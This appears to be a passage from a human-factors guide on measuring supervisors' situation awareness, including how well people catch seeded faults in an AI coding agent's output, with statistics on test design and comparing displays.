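| Meaning | Is the fuel level in this tank rising? | Do the drafted payments leave enough for Friday's wages? |
| Next state | Will this tank fall below its limit in the next 30 seconds? | Will the agent pay a doubtful invoice if the supplier doesn't reply by noon? |

Yes-or-no questions are quick to answer but easy to guess. With six questions on each level, as in this experiment, a person who guesses every answer has an 11% chance (7/64) of getting at least five right.

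### Asking during a freeze or during live work

In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the tester freezes a simulation at an unpredictable moment, blanks the displays and asks the supervisor about the state of the simulation. The tester then compares the answers with the actual state.

Endsley, who developed SAGAT, reported two experiments on the method in a chapter of *Situational Awareness in Complex Systems* (1994), edited by Gilson, Garland and Koonce. The first tested whether people forget the situation while they answer. Twelve former fighter pilots answered questions about a simulated air battle, and their errors did not increase over five or six minutes. The second tested whether the freezes disturb the task. Up to three freezes of up to two minutes each made no significant difference to how many aircraft the pilots shot down or lost.

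*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 systematic reviews of situation awareness measures and found the strongest evidence for the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). SAGAT detected an expected difference in awareness in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 that used it as intended. However, these figures come from reviews by Endsley, who developed SAGAT, and critics have argued that one of those reviews overestimated how well it predicts performance.

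Moens and colleagues recommend two or three freezes per scenario at random times, with the first no earlier than three minutes in and the others three to six minutes apart. Each should last at most two minutes and include about 10 to 15 questions. They advise against adding up the scores for the three levels, since a total could hide that a display improves one level but worsens another.

In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), researchers ask people questions while they work, with the displays still visible, and time the answers. People can postpone a question until they are ready, so the answers may come mostly from quiet moments. SPAM detected expected differences in only 64% of cases. It harmed performance or raised workload in six of 15 studies, whereas none of 11 studies found such harm from SAGAT.

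Live questions can also improve the awareness they are supposed to measure. In *Situation Awareness Prompts*, Kim, Borst and Mulder (2022) used them to try to improve the awareness of eight people supervising simulated automated air traffic control. A question appeared about every 100 seconds. When the automation failed, workload peaked less sharply if the earlier questions had been about what the situation meant and what would happen next, rather than about simpler facts. Some questions were unclear and led people to guess, so testers should try out the wording first.

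SAGAT measures what a supervisor knows without looking at the display, which matters if they must take over within seconds. SPAM measures how quickly they can find an answer on the display, which may be enough for a bookkeeper who has time to look things up.

### What each measure can miss

| Measure | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Questions during a freeze (SAGAT) | What the supervisor knows without looking | Skill at finding information; anything not asked about |
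| Questions during live work (SPAM) | How fast the supervisor can find an answer | Awareness at busy moments |
| Response to seeded faults | Whether the supervisor acts correctly in time | Why they missed a fault, or whether they caught it by luck |
| Eye tracking | Where the supervisor looked and for how long | Whether they understood what they saw |
| Workload ratings | How demanding the session felt | Short peaks; extra reading that did not feel hard |
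| A second task | How much attention was left for other work | What the supervisor knew about the automation |
| Bodily signals | Changes in effort or stress | What the supervisor knew; other causes of stress |

Seeded faults are the closest test of whether supervisors would notice a real problem, but a missing response is ambiguous. In the volume edited by Gilson and colleagues, Endsley describes a tester who deletes an aircraft from a radar screen. The operator may notice but do nothing because they assume the aircraft has landed or will reappear. A good seeded fault therefore has one clearly correct response, and the tester asks the operator afterwards what they noticed.

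Eye tracking has the opposite weakness, because it can show that a person looked at something but not that they understood it. The nine pilots who did nothing about "VNAV ALT" had looked at it. Ten studies covered by Moens and colleagues compared eye movements with SAGAT or similar questions, and only four found a significant correlation.

Bodily signals are weaker still as a measure of knowledge. Smith and colleagues fitted 31 people with six kinds of sensor, including ones for brain activity, heartbeat, breathing and eye movements, and used models to predict their awareness scores from the signals. On data not used to build the models, the signals accounted for 36% of the variation in total scores, 26% in scores for projecting the next state, 14% for perceiving the present one, and none for understanding what it meant. The signals may be useful for research, but nobody could use them to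 certify that a particular supervisor is aware.

No single measure is enough, because awareness and performance don't always match. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate association between them. A supervisor may know about a fault and choose the wrong remedy, or stop the agent for an unrelated reason and so prevent an error they never saw. A practical minimum is to combine questions, seeded faults and a second task.

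### Confident people who missed the fault

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) used seeded faults to study how people supervise an AI coding agent. The 36 participants, mostly intermediate programmers, each did six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, silently faulty in two and visibly faulty in two. Before finishing, participants had to run a set of automatic checks, which silently faulty code passed and visibly faulty code failed. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

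In one task, the agent wrote code to add up customers' charges, but the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A participant could expose the fault by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should total zero.

Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent faults for which there were usable results (39%). For 34 of the 43 unresolved faults (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher for resolved faults than for unresolved ones, at 4.30 versus 4.12 in the first three tasks and 4.22 versus 3.94 in the last three. People seem to have judged the code by whether it passed the checks they had thought of, so someone who didn't think of refunds, for example, would have had no reason to doubt it.

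Activity was a poor guide too, because most people did check something. The table shows how far they got.

| Step reached | Tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault from that evidence | 30 |
| Resolved it | 26 |

Participants resolved two more faults without such a targeted check. The largest loss came from general checks, such as rerunning the example supplied with the task or asking the agent to check its own work. In five tasks, people saw the evidence but misread it. Counting tests or messages to the agent would therefore be a misleading measure of how well someone was supervising.

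People made fewer separate looks per minute in tasks where they resolved the fault (147) than in tasks where they missed it (167). But the 16 participants who resolved one silent fault and missed the other made slightly more looks per minute in the task they got right. The overall difference may therefore depend more on who the participants were than on how well they were checking at the time. Heart and breathing measures showed no reliable difference.

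Time on task was a better indicator. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code, so the difference is partly a result of finding the fault. Time is also a poor guide for comparing different tasks. The fault that people caught least often (8%) was in a task that took 8.7 minutes on average, and the one they caught most often (75%) was in a task that took 6.1 minutes. A designer could still use time as a warning sign within one kind of task, for instance when someone accepts a long plan much faster than people usually do.

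People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked also helped somewhat to distinguish resolved faults (4.14) from missed ones (3.49). People use such scales differently, so a rating was useful mainly when compared with the same person's usual rating.

A visible failure may have made people more careful, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 silent faults that came right after a visible failure (12 people), but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between (six people). Even if every task counted as independent, the true rate could plausibly be between 29% and 71% in the first case and between 0.2% and 41% in the second. The paper's other totals imply 14 catches in these 35 tasks instead of 13, so one of the counts may be off by one. The result justifies a larger experiment but is too weak to base a design on.

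### How many faults a claim needs

A test with no misses can sound more convincing than it is. If each fault has a chance p of going unnoticed, and the results are independent, the chance of no misses in n faults is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit for p at 95% confidence is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n

| Seeded faults | Misses | Miss rate could be as high as |
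|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 30 | 1 | 14.9% |
| 59 | 0 | 5.0% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 473 | 1 | 1.0% |

After 30 faults without a miss, a designer can therefore claim only that supervisors probably miss fewer than about 10% of faults. Lowering that limit to 1% requires 300 faults without a miss, or 473 if supervisors miss one.

Independence is hard to achieve because some people are more careful than others, so one person's results tend to resemble each other. A standard correction divides the number of faults by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of faults per person and ρ measures the resemblance. Suppose ten supervisors each face 30 faults and ρ = 0.1. The divisor is 1 + 29 × 0.1 = 3.9, so the 300 faults give only as much information as about 77 independent ones, and the upper limit is about 4% instead of 1%.

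Repeating one kind of fault causes the same problem. Catch rates in the coding experiment ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the fault, so a tester who chose only easy faults would get a high catch rate that wouldn't hold for others. It is better to use many people and many kinds of fault, with few repetitions of each.

### Why frequent test faults flatter the result

The quickest way to collect 300 results is to put a fault in every second task, but people start to expect faults when they see them that often. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage search in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

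*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons of this kind from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more willing to say that nothing was there, a shift of 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. This shift may be exaggerated, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects. It was also larger when people were told after every item whether they were right, perhaps because they were repeatedly told that there was nothing to find. A tester should therefore give no more feedback than supervisors get in their normal work.

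Inserting extra targets can reverse part of the effect. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students look for a letter T among L shapes in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. Some students also saw 50 test displays mixed in with these, all containing a T, which raised the share of displays with a T to 25%. These students found more of the ordinary Ts, without a rise in false alarms. In another experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often the test displays contained it.

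Airports monitor screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. If the test images make screeners more vigilant, an employer who keeps using them benefits. But the detection rate measured this way applies only while the tests continue, and mainly to threats that resemble the test images. Searching a picture is also simpler than supervising an agent, so the effects may differ in size for supervisors.

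The coding experiment probably overstates everyday detection, because two thirds of its tasks contained a fault. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done, and the share of silent faults they resolved then rose from 28% to 51%. One participant said the results had made them suspect a trap. But another checked less because the tasks felt unimportant, and might be more careful at work.

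To estimate how often people catch faults in everyday work, the tester should place one or two faults per person in long stretches of normal tasks and report results for the first fault separately, since it is the easiest to miss. Anthropic's approval experiment went furthest in this direction, with one dangerous command for each of its 1,053 testers. However, at one fault per 100 tasks, 300 faults require 30,000 tasks. Few designers can run that many, so most will have to choose between a precise detection rate for alert people and a rough one for ordinary conditions, and should say which they are reporting.

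### Comparing two displays fairly

The fairest comparison usually has the same people use both displays, because people differ so much. Half should start with each display, in case they improve with practice or get tired. Nobody should see the same fault twice, so the tester needs two sets of faults. The sets should be swapped between the displays, or one display may score better because it was tested with the easier set. People need equal training on both displays, and the second task must be the same and equally important with each.

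The tester also has to count false alarms. In the invented results below, supervisors caught more faults with the detailed display.

| | Compact display | Detailed display |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded faults caught | 80% | 90% |
| False alarms on sound work | 5% | 20% |
| Ability to tell faults from sound work (d′) | 2.49 | 2.12 |
| Emails answered per hour | 12 | 9 |

The measure d′ comes from signal detection theory, which separates how well people can distinguish two things from how ready they are to raise an alarm. It is calculated as

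d′ = z(share of faults caught) − z(share of false alarms)

where z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. For the compact display, this gives 0.84 − (−1.64), or 2.49 before rounding. By this measure people distinguished faults better with the compact display, and caught fewer only because they were slower to raise an alarm. If they had accepted false alarms on 20% of sound work, the theory predicts that they would have caught 95% of the faults. The designer could therefore keep the compact display, which also leaves more time for emails, and tell supervisors to stop the agent more readily.

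Detecting a real difference between displays takes more faults than most experiments include. If a new display halves the miss rate from 40% to 20%, a tester needs about 82 independent faults per display for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the 5% level. If it halves the rate from 10% to 5%, the tester needs about 435 per display.
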